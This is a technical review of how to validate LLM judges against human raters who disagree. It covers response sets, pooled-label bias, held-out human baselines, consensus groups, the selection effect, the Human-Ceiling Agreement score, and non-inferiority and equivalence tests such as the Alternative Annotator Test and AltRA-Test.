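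Researchers like these measures because they don't require a single correct label. *Beyond correlation* (2024) proposes a version of Jensen-Shannon divergence as a supplement to correlation, after finding that the same ratings gave a correlation of 0.49 or 0.60, depending on how they were averaged. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from human emotion labels was 0.30 for a small model fine-tuned on the task and 0.45 to 0.59 for four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

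The number of votes affects these figures too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine LLM judges with 100 human labels on each of 1,000 sentence pairs, which people had sorted into three categories. Total variation between the judges' votes and the human labels averaged 0.19 on the third of pairs where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. The paper takes this as a sign that the judges converge on one answer when people are divided. That is probably part of the reason, but nine votes are also a small sample. If people split evenly among three categories, nine independent votes drawn from the same distribution would still differ from it by about 0.18 on average. Sampling noise is smaller when people mostly agree, so the gap would grow with human disagreement even if the judges' votes were drawn from the human distribution.

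Distributional measures also can't recover information that the rating form didn't collect, such as which answers a rater would accept as reasonable. A judge whose forced choices split 65/35, as the human raters' do, scores a perfect 0 on all three measures, whether or not it would rate the same answers as reasonable.

### Choosing a judge by response sets

Suppose two judges rate Dave's birthday message many times. Judge A has the same response sets as the first group of raters above, and it always chooses "not toxic" when its response set contains both ratings. Judge B's response set only ever contains one rating at a time.

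| | Choose "toxic" when forced | Find "toxic" reasonable | Find "not toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Judge A | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Judge B | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Judge B gets a perfect score when measured on forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues recommend using the *mean squared error* between response sets instead. This is the squared difference between the human share and the judge's share for each option, summed over the options and averaged over the items. On this item, Judge A scores 0 and Judge B scores 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

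The difference can affect decisions. If a platform hides messages that at least 70% of people could reasonably call toxic, it should hide this one. It would do so if it relied on Judge A, but not if it relied on Judge B.

To see how often this happens, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks covering the toxicity of comments, the quality of summaries, logical relations between sentences and the factual accuracy of text. The models answered each item repeatedly, both by forced choice and with response sets. The human ratings were all forced choices and came from existing datasets, some with 100 ratings per item and others with only three.

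The researchers therefore had to estimate the human response sets with a model. It has one *sensitivity parameter*, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For Dave's message, 35% of raters chose "not toxic", and 15% of all raters chose it but also found "toxic" reasonable, so the parameter is 15/35, or 0.43. The researchers could measure the parameter directly for the LLMs, and it varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. For the human raters, they tried parameter values across the range they had seen in the LLMs.

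*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests LLM judges in two practical uses. One is content filtering, scored by how often the LLM and the people make the same decision to hide or show an output. The other is estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's outputs that are toxic. For each agreement measure, the paper takes the LLM that scored best and checks how well it performs in both uses. LLMs picked with the standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets. In an example from the paper's README, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked only fourth under forced choice.

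Rankings could be wrong even when the model assumed that people were never in doubt, because the LLMs were still uncertain. On the fluency task, KL divergence with the judge as the reference ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. But on one of the sentence-relation tasks, Cohen's kappa and the practical test ranked the same LLM first.

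The outcome depends mainly on whether people and judges lean the same way when in doubt. In a further simulation with 50 artificial judges, all the agreement measures worked about equally well for choosing a judge when both leaned the same way. Their performance differed when, for example, people tended to choose "toxic" in doubtful cases and the judge tended to choose "not toxic". A developer can't tell from forced choices alone which situation applies.

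### Repairing forced-choice data

A developer who already has forced choices can still use them. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 extra ratings in which people give both a forced choice and a response set for the same item. The developer can then estimate how often people who choose one answer also accept another, and use that rate to correct the existing forced choices. If 43% of those who chose "not toxic" also ticked "toxic" in their response set, the corrected share of raters who would include "toxic" for Dave's message is 65% + 0.43 × 35% = 80%.

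In the experiments, the correction worked almost as well as full response sets. But it applied the same rate of doubt to every item in a task, and doubt is probably concentrated in borderline items like Dave's message. The 100 extra ratings should therefore include both clear and borderline items, so the developer can check whether the rate is the same for both.

If no extra ratings can be collected, the paper recommends KL divergence with the human ratings as the reference. KL divergence did almost as well as response sets until the human sensitivity parameter reached roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The README recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, so the choice between the two seems unsettled. Both keep information that a majority vote discards, but Jensen-Shannon has the practical advantage of always being finite.

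It is unclear how far to trust the 31%, since nobody in the study actually ticked response sets. The study also modeled doubt in only one direction, treating everyone who chose the positive option as certain. For Dave's message, this would put the share who find "not toxic" reasonable at no more than 35%, when the true figure is 50%. The 31% is better read as a worst case under plausible assumptions than as a typical loss. Many of the LLMs are also old, although a newer judge could still resolve doubt differently from people.

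The method works only with a fixed list of options, so it doesn't cover scores such as 73 out of 100. Even a short scale is difficult, because raters can tick the grades 1 to 5 in 31 combinations, far too many to estimate from the eight ratings per summary in one of the datasets. Guerdan and colleagues reduced that scale to two options, counting 4 and 5 as positive. They also warn that one to three ratings per item show too little of the spread of human opinion, whatever measure is used.

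### Asking people for response sets

Guerdan and colleagues think response sets could take raters more effort than forced choice when there are many options to consider, but less on simple yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to struggle over which answer to pick.

Raters may also tick the first plausible option and stop. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite survey research that found this habit with "select all that apply" questions. They instead asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits that an image might show. Each image received about six sets of answers. The drawback is that raters make ten decisions per image rather than one.

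The study used two kinds of images: ordinary handwritten digits and deliberately ambiguous ones that a model generated by blending two digits. People's answers varied on 40% of the ordinary digits and 81% of the ambiguous ones, even though Krippendorff's alpha was high, at 0.97 and 0.84 respectively. The ambiguous images came with label distributions from another model, and for about a third of them the most likely digit changed once people had rated them. This is a reason to collect response sets from people instead of having a model predict them.

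A project can also collect response sets and then lose the information in the analysis. Pavlovic and colleagues turned each person's answers into shares that add up to 1 before averaging over people, which suited their purpose of training image classifiers. For Dave's message, however, this method would give half a vote to each option for everyone who ticked both, again producing 65% "toxic" and 35% "not toxic". Counting the people who ticked each option, and letting the total exceed 100%, preserves the 80% and 50%.

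### Disagreement as information

Many researchers now argue that a project should keep disagreement in its data, and some evidence suggests that much of this disagreement reflects the material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 LLMs agreed with a human coder about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on texts that divided people, in the seven studies with the more reliable human labels. Some drop in agreement is inevitable, because no rater can agree with everyone on a text that divides people. But if people and models have trouble with the same texts, the texts or the instructions are likely to be at least partly responsible.

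Missing ratings can also look like disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) analyzed the emotions that three research assistants had marked in 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant marked an emotion in 1,593 passages, another in 1,369 and the third in only 184. The form had a separate "no emotion" option, so the third assistant's blanks were missing ratings.

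Even vote shares don't always show how raters disagree. If half the raters mark only "sadness" and the other half mark only "fear", each emotion has a share of 50%. The shares are the same if half the raters mark both emotions and the other half mark neither. The first pattern suggests that raters interpret the output differently, while the second suggests that some raters see more emotion than others. Öhman and colleagues therefore argue for looking at each rater's labels before summarizing them. This requires a dataset that keeps those labels along with an identifier for each rater.

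The opposing view is that a moderation system has to hide a message or show it, and accurately representing human disagreement doesn't determine which it should do. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that distributional measures test whether a model matches the spread of human opinion, not whether it makes good decisions. If a platform follows the majority and 65% of people call a message toxic, the earlier judge that always chose "toxic" makes the right decision. The judge that chose it in 45% of runs would usually make the wrong one, despite scoring better on all three distributional measures.

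*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two legitimate aims. *Descriptive* annotation asks raters for their own views, as a survey does. *Prescriptive* annotation asks them all to apply one view, which the guidelines spell out. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) treats content moderation as prescriptive. Raters may still disagree under prescriptive guidelines, though. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may differ even over criminal law, which has some of the strictest definitions.

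Having to make one decision is a good reason to have a decision rule, but a weak reason to discard ratings before applying it. An app for schoolchildren might hide any message that 30% of people could reasonably call toxic, while a forum for adults might set the threshold at 90%. At 80%, Dave's message would be hidden on the app and stay on the forum, and the same response sets can be used for both decisions. A stored majority label of "toxic" would be enough for the app's decision but not for the forum's.

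When a company already has a policy that settles the matter, writing the policy into the instructions makes more sense than surveying opinions. Response sets are still useful in a pilot, because raters who tick both options have found a case that the rubric doesn't cover. For Dave's message, it might be enough to tell raters to assume that the sender and recipient are strangers.

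## Comparing a judge with humans who disagree

Papers that use an LLM judge often defend it by reporting that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* is a typical example. Three pairs of people decided whether 90 chatbot responses broke a design rule, such as the rule against flattery, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, did the same. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between two people and 0.71 between the judge and a person.

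Both figures compare individual raters, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But it is rather imprecise, since kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 across the three human pairs and from 0.43 to 0.86 between the judge and individual people.

Agreement also varied by rule, which the pooled figures don't show. In a second study, with 20 new responses for each of nine rules, kappa was 0.73 between people and 0.65 between the judge and a person. On flattery, the figures were 0.76 and 0.44. On fake hesitations and overly casual speech, the judge agreed with people more (0.65) than they agreed with each other (0.47). With only 20 responses per rule, each of these gaps could be partly due to chance. The flattery gap is more credible than most because two other judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had even lower kappas with people on that rule.

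### Why a pooled label favors the judge

Many papers measure how well the judge matches a *pooled label*, usually the majority vote or the median of the human ratings, and compare the result with the agreement between individual people. This favors the judge, because pooling cancels out some of the individual raters' mistakes.

Suppose half of all answers deserve a pass, and five people each give the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two of them will agree on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²), but the majority of the five will be right 99% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time will match the majority on 89% of answers. Kappa is 0.79 between the judge and the majority but only 0.64 between two people, even though the judge is as accurate as each person. Even a judge that was wrong on 17% of answers would match the majority 82% of the time, as often as two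 people agree, and would therefore appear to be as good as a human.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark in which models derive formulas from data, makes this kind of comparison and calls it standard practice. Five experts checked 135 items for each of three scores. On whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory, the judge had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts' majority vote, while the ten pairs of experts had kappas from 0.62 to 0.88. On whether a formula behaved like a plausible scientific law, the judge's kappa was 0.82, at the bottom of the experts' range (0.82 to 0.91), even though a majority vote is easier to match than a single expert. The paper also gives the judge's kappa with each individual expert, from 0.66 to 0.88. These values are better to compare with the kappas between experts, and they support the judge reasonably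 well.

Pooling matters less when people nearly always agree. In *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026), two biologists and a judge checked whether 27 steps of a biological process named the right starting molecules. The biologists had an alpha of 0.93 with each other. The judge had an alpha of 0.41 with one biologist, 0.49 with the other and 0.41 with their pooled label, so it clearly agreed less with the biologists than they did with each other, whichever comparison is used. The pooling rule was unusual because a label was positive only if both biologists marked it positive. This makes the pooled label stricter than either person, whereas a median falls between them.

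### The held-out human baseline

To fix this, researchers can score a person against the same target as the judge. They leave out one rater, pool the others' ratings and measure how well the left-out rater matches the pooled result, then repeat this for every rater. This gives the *held-out human baseline*. In the example above, a sixth person with 90% accuracy would match the majority of the other five on 89% of answers, the same rate as the judge.

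He and colleagues applied this baseline to three published sets of software engineering ratings, using the judge that had done best in each original study.

| What people rated | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to code) | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

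The summaries have separate ratings for content, conciseness and fluency, in each of two programming languages, Java and Python. The commit messages have one rating for how well they describe what changed ("What") and another for how well they explain the reason ("Why"). That makes nine comparisons with the readability ratings. All of them use ordinal alpha, with the median as the pooled label, and each produces three gaps:

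- The *raw gap* is the alpha among the people minus the alpha between the judge and the pooled label.
- The *matched gap* replaces the alpha among the people with the held-out human baseline.
- The *pairwise gap* uses no pooled label. It treats the judge as one more rater, and subtracts the average alpha between the judge and each person from the average alpha between two people.

A positive gap means that people are ahead. The table shows four of the nine comparisons, with gaps calculated before rounding.

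| | Among people | Held-out human | Judge and pooled label | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| Commit messages, What | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |

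The judge is ahead of people on the raw gap for Why and readability, but people lead on the matched and pairwise gaps in all nine comparisons. Their lead is small for Why and uncertain for readability, where the interval around the pairwise gap includes zero.

The study that first published the commit messages measured GPT-4's agreement with the average of six people, then compared it with the agreement between pairs of people. It concluded that GPT-4 performed about as well as a human evaluator. That was nearly right for Why, but GPT-4 was well behind on every measure for What.

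The matched gap needs a reasonably large panel. With three raters, the held-out person is compared with the median of only two others, which is hardly steadier than a single rating. This is why the held-out baseline for the summaries (0.84) is so close to the alpha among people (0.81). The match isn't quite exact in larger panels either. For commit messages, the judge is compared with the median of all six raters, but the held-out person is compared with the median of the other five.

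The pairwise gap avoids both problems and seems the better choice for panels of two or three. It shows how the judge compares with a typical rater, but a formal test is needed to decide whether the judge could replace one. The matched gap is more relevant if a project will use pooled labels as its standard.

### Grouping items by human consensus

A single agreement figure for a whole benchmark combines items that people find easy with items they disagree on. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues proposed calculating agreement separately for each level of human consensus. In MNLI, one of their datasets, each item has five human labels for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

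| People who chose the most common label | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge does worse than people on the items where they are unanimous and better on the rest, so over all items it appears to do as well as they do. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that noisy labels had made the judge falsely appear to reach human level.

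He and colleagues kept the *consensus groups* and added a held-out human to each. For commit messages, consensus is high if all six people gave the same score, partial if their scores differ by one point at most, and low if they differ by two or more. These are the results for Why:

| Consensus | Share of messages | Among people | Held-out human | GPT-4 and pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
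| Partial | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Low | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

On the contested messages, GPT-4's agreement with a pooled label is 0.63, while agreement among people is 0.40. Comparing each person with a pooled label too cuts GPT-4's lead to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 still has a small but significant lead of 0.07.

The figures in this table should be compared across a row, not down a column. GPT-4 has a lower alpha on the unanimous messages (0.58) than on the contested ones (0.63). The unanimous scores were heavily skewed, which lowers alpha, so the lower value doesn't mean that GPT-4 made larger errors on those messages.

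In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of the items. The judge also matched the most common label less often when fewer annotators had chosen it, which the paper presents as evidence that human disagreement measures difficulty. That is plausible, but a label that won by three votes to two is also more likely to change with a different group of annotators. Some annotators may have found more than one label reasonable, which only response sets would reveal.

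### The selection effect

Grouping items by disagreement can make a poor judge look better than the human raters. Suppose three people pass or fail a set of answers, and a researcher picks out the answers on which they disagree. Each of these has a two-to-one split, so only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, and agreement among people is 33% however careful they were. A judge that picks labels at random will agree with 50% of the individual ratings on average, and so appear to do better than the people. In a simulation by Elangovan and colleagues, when enough items were disputed, random labels also seemed to agree with the human majority better than people agreed with each other.

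A held-out baseline doesn't solve this, because the held-out person's rating helped to decide which items count as contested. The problem is clearest in the scores for the content of code summaries. Where all three people gave different scores (4% of Java summaries and 12% of Python summaries), GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out human baseline was close to zero for both. The matched gap was −0.43 in each language, a large and statistically significant lead for the judge.

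To find out how much of this lead came from the selection, He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person. They held out one of the three ratings and called a summary contested if the other two raters disagreed. They then compared how well the held-out rating matched the other two raters' pooled label with how well those two raters matched each other. They repeated this for each of the three ratings.

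| Apparent lead on contested summaries | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human as the judge | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo as the judge | 0.26 | 0.30 |

People can't be better than themselves on average, so the human lead must come from the selection. GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, so it isn't evidence that the model judges contested summaries better than a person would.

Six people rated the commit messages, which allows a cleaner check that uses three people's ratings to identify contested messages and the other three's for the human baseline and the pooled label. Averaged over all 20 ways to split the raters, GPT-4's lead on contested Why messages was only 0.03.

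Selection also inflates human agreement on high-consensus items. Raters agree perfectly on unanimous items because those items were chosen for perfect agreement, and a new human rater would not do as well. When the other five raters alone decided which messages were unanimous, the held-out person's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for What and 0.76 for Why. GPT-4 was still significantly behind. On readability, however, Mistral Large's shortfall in the high-consensus group fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. The alpha of 1.00 in the MNLI table is therefore too high a standard for a judge that only needs to match a typical person.

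*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* used two of its three coders to classify texts as clear or ambiguous and scored the LLMs against the third. This separation makes the drop in LLM agreement on ambiguous texts more convincing, but it can't show whether a person would have done better on them. With two possible labels, the third coder always agrees with exactly one of two coders who disagree, so a human baseline for those texts would always be 50%.

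### Newer models and multi-agent judges

He and colleagues also tested three newer models and two methods that combine several agents. In CodeVisionary, LLM agents score an item separately and then negotiate a common score. SE-Jury combines the verdicts of several judging strategies. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini because a larger model would have cost too much. The table gives each judge's alpha with the pooled label over all items.

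| | Held-out human | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, content (Java) | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Summaries, conciseness (Java) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Summaries, conciseness (Python) | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Commit messages, What | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
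| Commit messages, Why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The three newer models did significantly worse than the held-out human on every criterion. No newer judge beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons, and all five did worse than GPT-4 on "Why".

These results don't necessarily mean that newer models understand code less well. The models received the original studies' prompts word for word, and a model with a stricter idea of conciseness than the raters would get a low alpha even if it applied that idea consistently. A clearer rubric might help a lot, but the study didn't test this. Stronger models have also come out since.

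The exceptions all involve the multi-agent methods. CodeVisionary was about level with the held-out human on conciseness, and both methods scored above the human baseline on readability. Neither readability lead was significant at first, but CodeVisionary's became significant when the judge and the held-out person were compared with the same eight-rater median. One possible reason for these exceptions is that a score negotiated by several agents is steadier than one person's opinion, as a pooled label is. If so, a small panel of people would be a fairer comparison than a single person.

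### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Consensus groups are awkward for ranking judges, because they produce several figures per judge and depend on where the researcher draws the lines. He and colleagues therefore propose a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA). It starts from three average distances for each item, measured in points on the scale:

- *C* is the distance between two people.
- *D* is the distance between the judge and a person.
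- *R* is the distance between a random scorer and a person. The random scorer ignores the item and draws from all the scores that people gave in the benchmark.

On a single item, (*R* − *D*)/(*R* − *C*) is the share of the distance from random scoring to human agreement that the judge has covered. This ratio becomes unstable when people agree barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. HCA instead gives each item a weight *w*, equal to *R* − *C* or to zero if that is negative, and adds up the two parts separately:

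HCA = sum of *w*(*R* − *D*) / sum of *w*(*R* − *C*)

A judge that does no better than the random scorer gets 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to one another gets 1. The paper illustrates this with three items from a benchmark in which people use each score from 1 to 5 equally often:

| Human scores | Judge | *C* | *R* | *D* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
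| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | any | 2.67 | 1.73 | – | 0 |

HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1)/(2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. The third item has no effect because the people's scores on it were further from each other than random scores would have been from them.

The weights shift the score heavily towards items on which people agree. In the Why data, contested messages make up 50% of the messages but get 17% of the weight, while unanimous messages make up 21% and get 44% of the weight. For What, 8.5% of the messages get 46% of the weight. Depending on the criterion, between 4% and 34% of items don't count.

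Because HCA uses plain distances, it can help to explain a low alpha. On the unanimous Why messages, Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03, which looks very poor. But its HCA for Why was 0.76, and the unanimous messages carry a lot of weight in that figure, so most of its errors on them were probably small. On the conciseness of Java summaries, by contrast, the three newer models had HCAs between −0.32 and −0.42, which means their scores were further from people's than random draws would have been.

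HCA's human reference is 1, but a judge can exceed it by choosing the middle of the human scores. The judge did so on the second item above, where its score was closer to the human scores than they were to each other. This helps explain why CodeVisionary reached 1.13 on readability. According to the paper, a score above 1 does not necessarily mean better judgment.

The second problem works in the opposite direction. The weights are larger for items on which these particular people happened to agree, which is the selection effect again. A new person rating the same items would probably score below 1, so a judge that scores 0.9 may be closer to human level than it appears.

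HCA is also uninformative when people barely agree. He et al. measure agreement by dividing the average weight by the average distance between people. The result is 0.19 for readability and between 0.74 and 2.30 for the other criteria. On readability, most judges' intervals overlap, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.8, so the ranking means little.

HCA seems useful for choosing between judges when clear-cut items matter most. It gives almost no information about contested items, for which He and colleagues recommend keeping human review. They also recommend reporting HCA alongside the consensus groups.

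### The choice of panel

All these baselines assume that the panel consists of the right people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers, both of which had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' mean ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

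A held-out crowdworker had a correlation of 0.62 with the rest of the crowd panel, so the crowdworkers were responding to something in common, and random or careless ratings don't explain the second figure. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The judge's correlation with experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model in the family to 0.55 for one 64 times larger, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

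The experts and the crowd apparently rated different things. Differences among the 16 systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on the article being summarized. The experts are clearly more useful to a developer who wants to rank summarization systems, although this doesn't prove that their ratings are correct.

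A held-out expert had a correlation of 0.76 with the other two, well above the judge's 0.55, but this baseline may be too high. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second, when their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The judge wasn't shown the experts' scores, so the first-round scores would give a fairer baseline.

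## Testing whether a judge can replace a human rater

The baselines in the last section show how far a judge falls short of people, but a developer must still decide whether the judge can replace a person. Suppose three people have an alpha of 0.60 on 100 answers, and alpha drops to 0.58 when the judge's scores replace one person's. To decide, the developer needs to know more than these coefficients, including how large a drop is acceptable and how much of this one is due to chance.

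In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran a replacement test on 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The judge passed in 12 of them even though alpha had fallen slightly. In another four, the estimate was too uncertain for the judge to pass, even though alpha had held steady or risen.

A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the LLM judge is worse than the human rater by more than an agreed margin, and the judge passes only if the data make that unlikely. An *equivalence test* also requires evidence that the judge isn't better by more than the margin. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it starts from the assumption that the two are equally good, so a developer could make the judge pass by collecting too few scores to detect a difference.

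A judge that agrees with people much more closely than they agree with each other will pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test. Failing such a judge makes little sense when the goal is to score a chatbot, but it does make sense in research on how people's opinions differ, where unusually consistent labels would misrepresent those opinions.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out one human rater at a time, as in the held-out human baseline, and check for each item whether the judge or that rater better matches the other human raters.

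Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each pass or fail 100 answers, and the test leaves Ana out first. For each answer, the test counts how many of Ben and Chloe agree with Ana and how many agree with the judge. The one with more agreement is the better match, and a tie counts for both. If the judge matches better on 12 answers, Ana matches better on 18, and they tie on 70, the judge is at least as good as Ana on 82% of answers, and Ana is at least as good as the judge on 88%. For numerical scores, the test uses the distance from Ben's and Chloe's scores instead.

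The test then subtracts an allowance from Ana's figure, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points if the raters are experts, 15 if they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 10 if they are crowdworkers. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's 82% is significantly above the reduced figure. Ana's lead before the allowance is 6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. The judge still wins if she is an expert (*p* = 0.006), but not if she is a crowdworker (*p* = 0.23).

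The same comparison is then repeated for Ben and Chloe. Each extra comparison gives the judge another chance to win by luck, and the comparisons are not independent, since each person is also part of the standard for the others. The *Benjamini-Yekutieli correction* accounts for both problems by requiring smaller p-values. With three raters, the judge beats all three if every p-value is below about 0.027. Otherwise, it beats two of them only if both their p-values are below about 0.018. The judge's *winning rate* is the share of people it beats, and it passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

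The t-test needs at least 30 items per rater. In most of the datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined, the best judge started to pass before 100 items with an allowance of 20 points, and between 100 and 150 with an allowance of 10.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Most of the MT-Bench comparisons in this experiment had only two human votes, so leaving one person out usually left a single person as the standard. The researchers recommend at least three raters for this reason.

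A poor judge can pass the test when most items have the same label. In a collection of news summaries, experts gave the top score of 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would tie with the left-out expert on at least 89% of the summaries and pass. Mistral-7B gave mostly 5s and passed on this criterion, although its scores across all four criteria had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels, so that the few inconsistent summaries count as much in total as the many consistent ones.

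### When each person scores only a few items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who gave each score, and each person must have scored enough items for a t-test. Large projects often meet neither condition. In a hate speech dataset that Omar and colleagues used, 7,912 people labeled about six of the relevant items each. In a dataset on the persuasiveness of arguments, nobody labeled more than two. A t-test on six items can hardly ever show that a judge is good enough, even if the judge is excellent.

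Of the 20 datasets in that study, 11 were unsuitable for the Alternative Annotator Test. Seven had no information identifying the raters, and in the other four, too few people had scored enough items. Calderon and colleagues mention combining people who scored different items into one artificial rater as a workaround, but they don't consider it ideal. Combining raters mixes people with different standards and makes the results noisier.

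### A test of equivalence

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalence test called a "Statistical Turing Test". The test replaces each person in a group with the judge, one at a time, and uses bootstrap samples of the items to compare the average alpha of the mixed groups with that of the all-human group. Two one-sided t-tests then check whether the difference is within a margin of zero. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who scored the same items. The test needs at least 80 items, at least four raters and a record of who gave each score.

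GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with and without the model. It failed on the truthfulness of political statements, where alpha was 0.098 among people and 0.100 with the model. He, Leng and colleagues attribute the failure to a small margin and variable estimates, and consider fact-checking harder to imitate than film rating.

Both results are open to doubt. The margin for the political statements, 0.034 give or take 0.030, was barely distinguishable from zero. If two groups of people happen to have the same alpha, the margin is zero and no judge can pass. The t-tests also treat each bootstrap sample as a separate observation, so drawing more samples can lower the p-value without any new ratings. On the film ratings, p-values did tend to fall as the number of bootstrap samples rose.

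Even more worrying, random labels used as a control came closer to passing the test on the political statements than the model did. Both failed, but the random labels had a p-value of 0.092 and the model had 0.155. The random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090, because one person in a group of 43 has little effect on it.

### AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the Alternative Annotator Test, designed AltRA-Test for projects in which different people score different items. It is a non-inferiority test that uses only the set of human labels on each item, so it doesn't matter who gave them. Every item needs at least three. The procedure is:

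1. Draw as many items as the dataset has, at random and with replacement.
2. For each item drawn, pick *k* of its human labels at random. These form the human panel, and *k* is usually 3.
3. Make a mixed panel by replacing one of those *k* labels, also at random, with the judge's label.
4. Calculate alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels, and subtract the first from the second.
5. Add the margin, which is *c* × (3/*k*) × (1 − human alpha).
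6. Repeat a few hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The constant *c* sets how much extra disagreement is acceptable, and the recommended value is 0.1. If human alpha is 0.60, human disagreement is 0.40, and with panels of three the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. The mixed panels must therefore stay above 0.56. (In practice, each repetition recalculates human alpha and the margin.)

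The factor 3/*k* is there because one label has less effect in a larger panel. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs include the judge, but in a panel of ten only nine of the 45 pairs do. Without the factor, a poor judge could pass because the panel was large, as random labels nearly did among the 43 people.

The pairs also show what the margin means for the judge itself. If the judge and the people use each label about equally often, the alpha of a mixed panel of three is one-third human alpha and two-thirds the alpha between the judge and a person. The last column of this table follows from that:

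| Human alpha | Margin | Lowest acceptable alpha, mixed panel | Lowest acceptable alpha, judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.890 | 0.885 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.560 | 0.540 |
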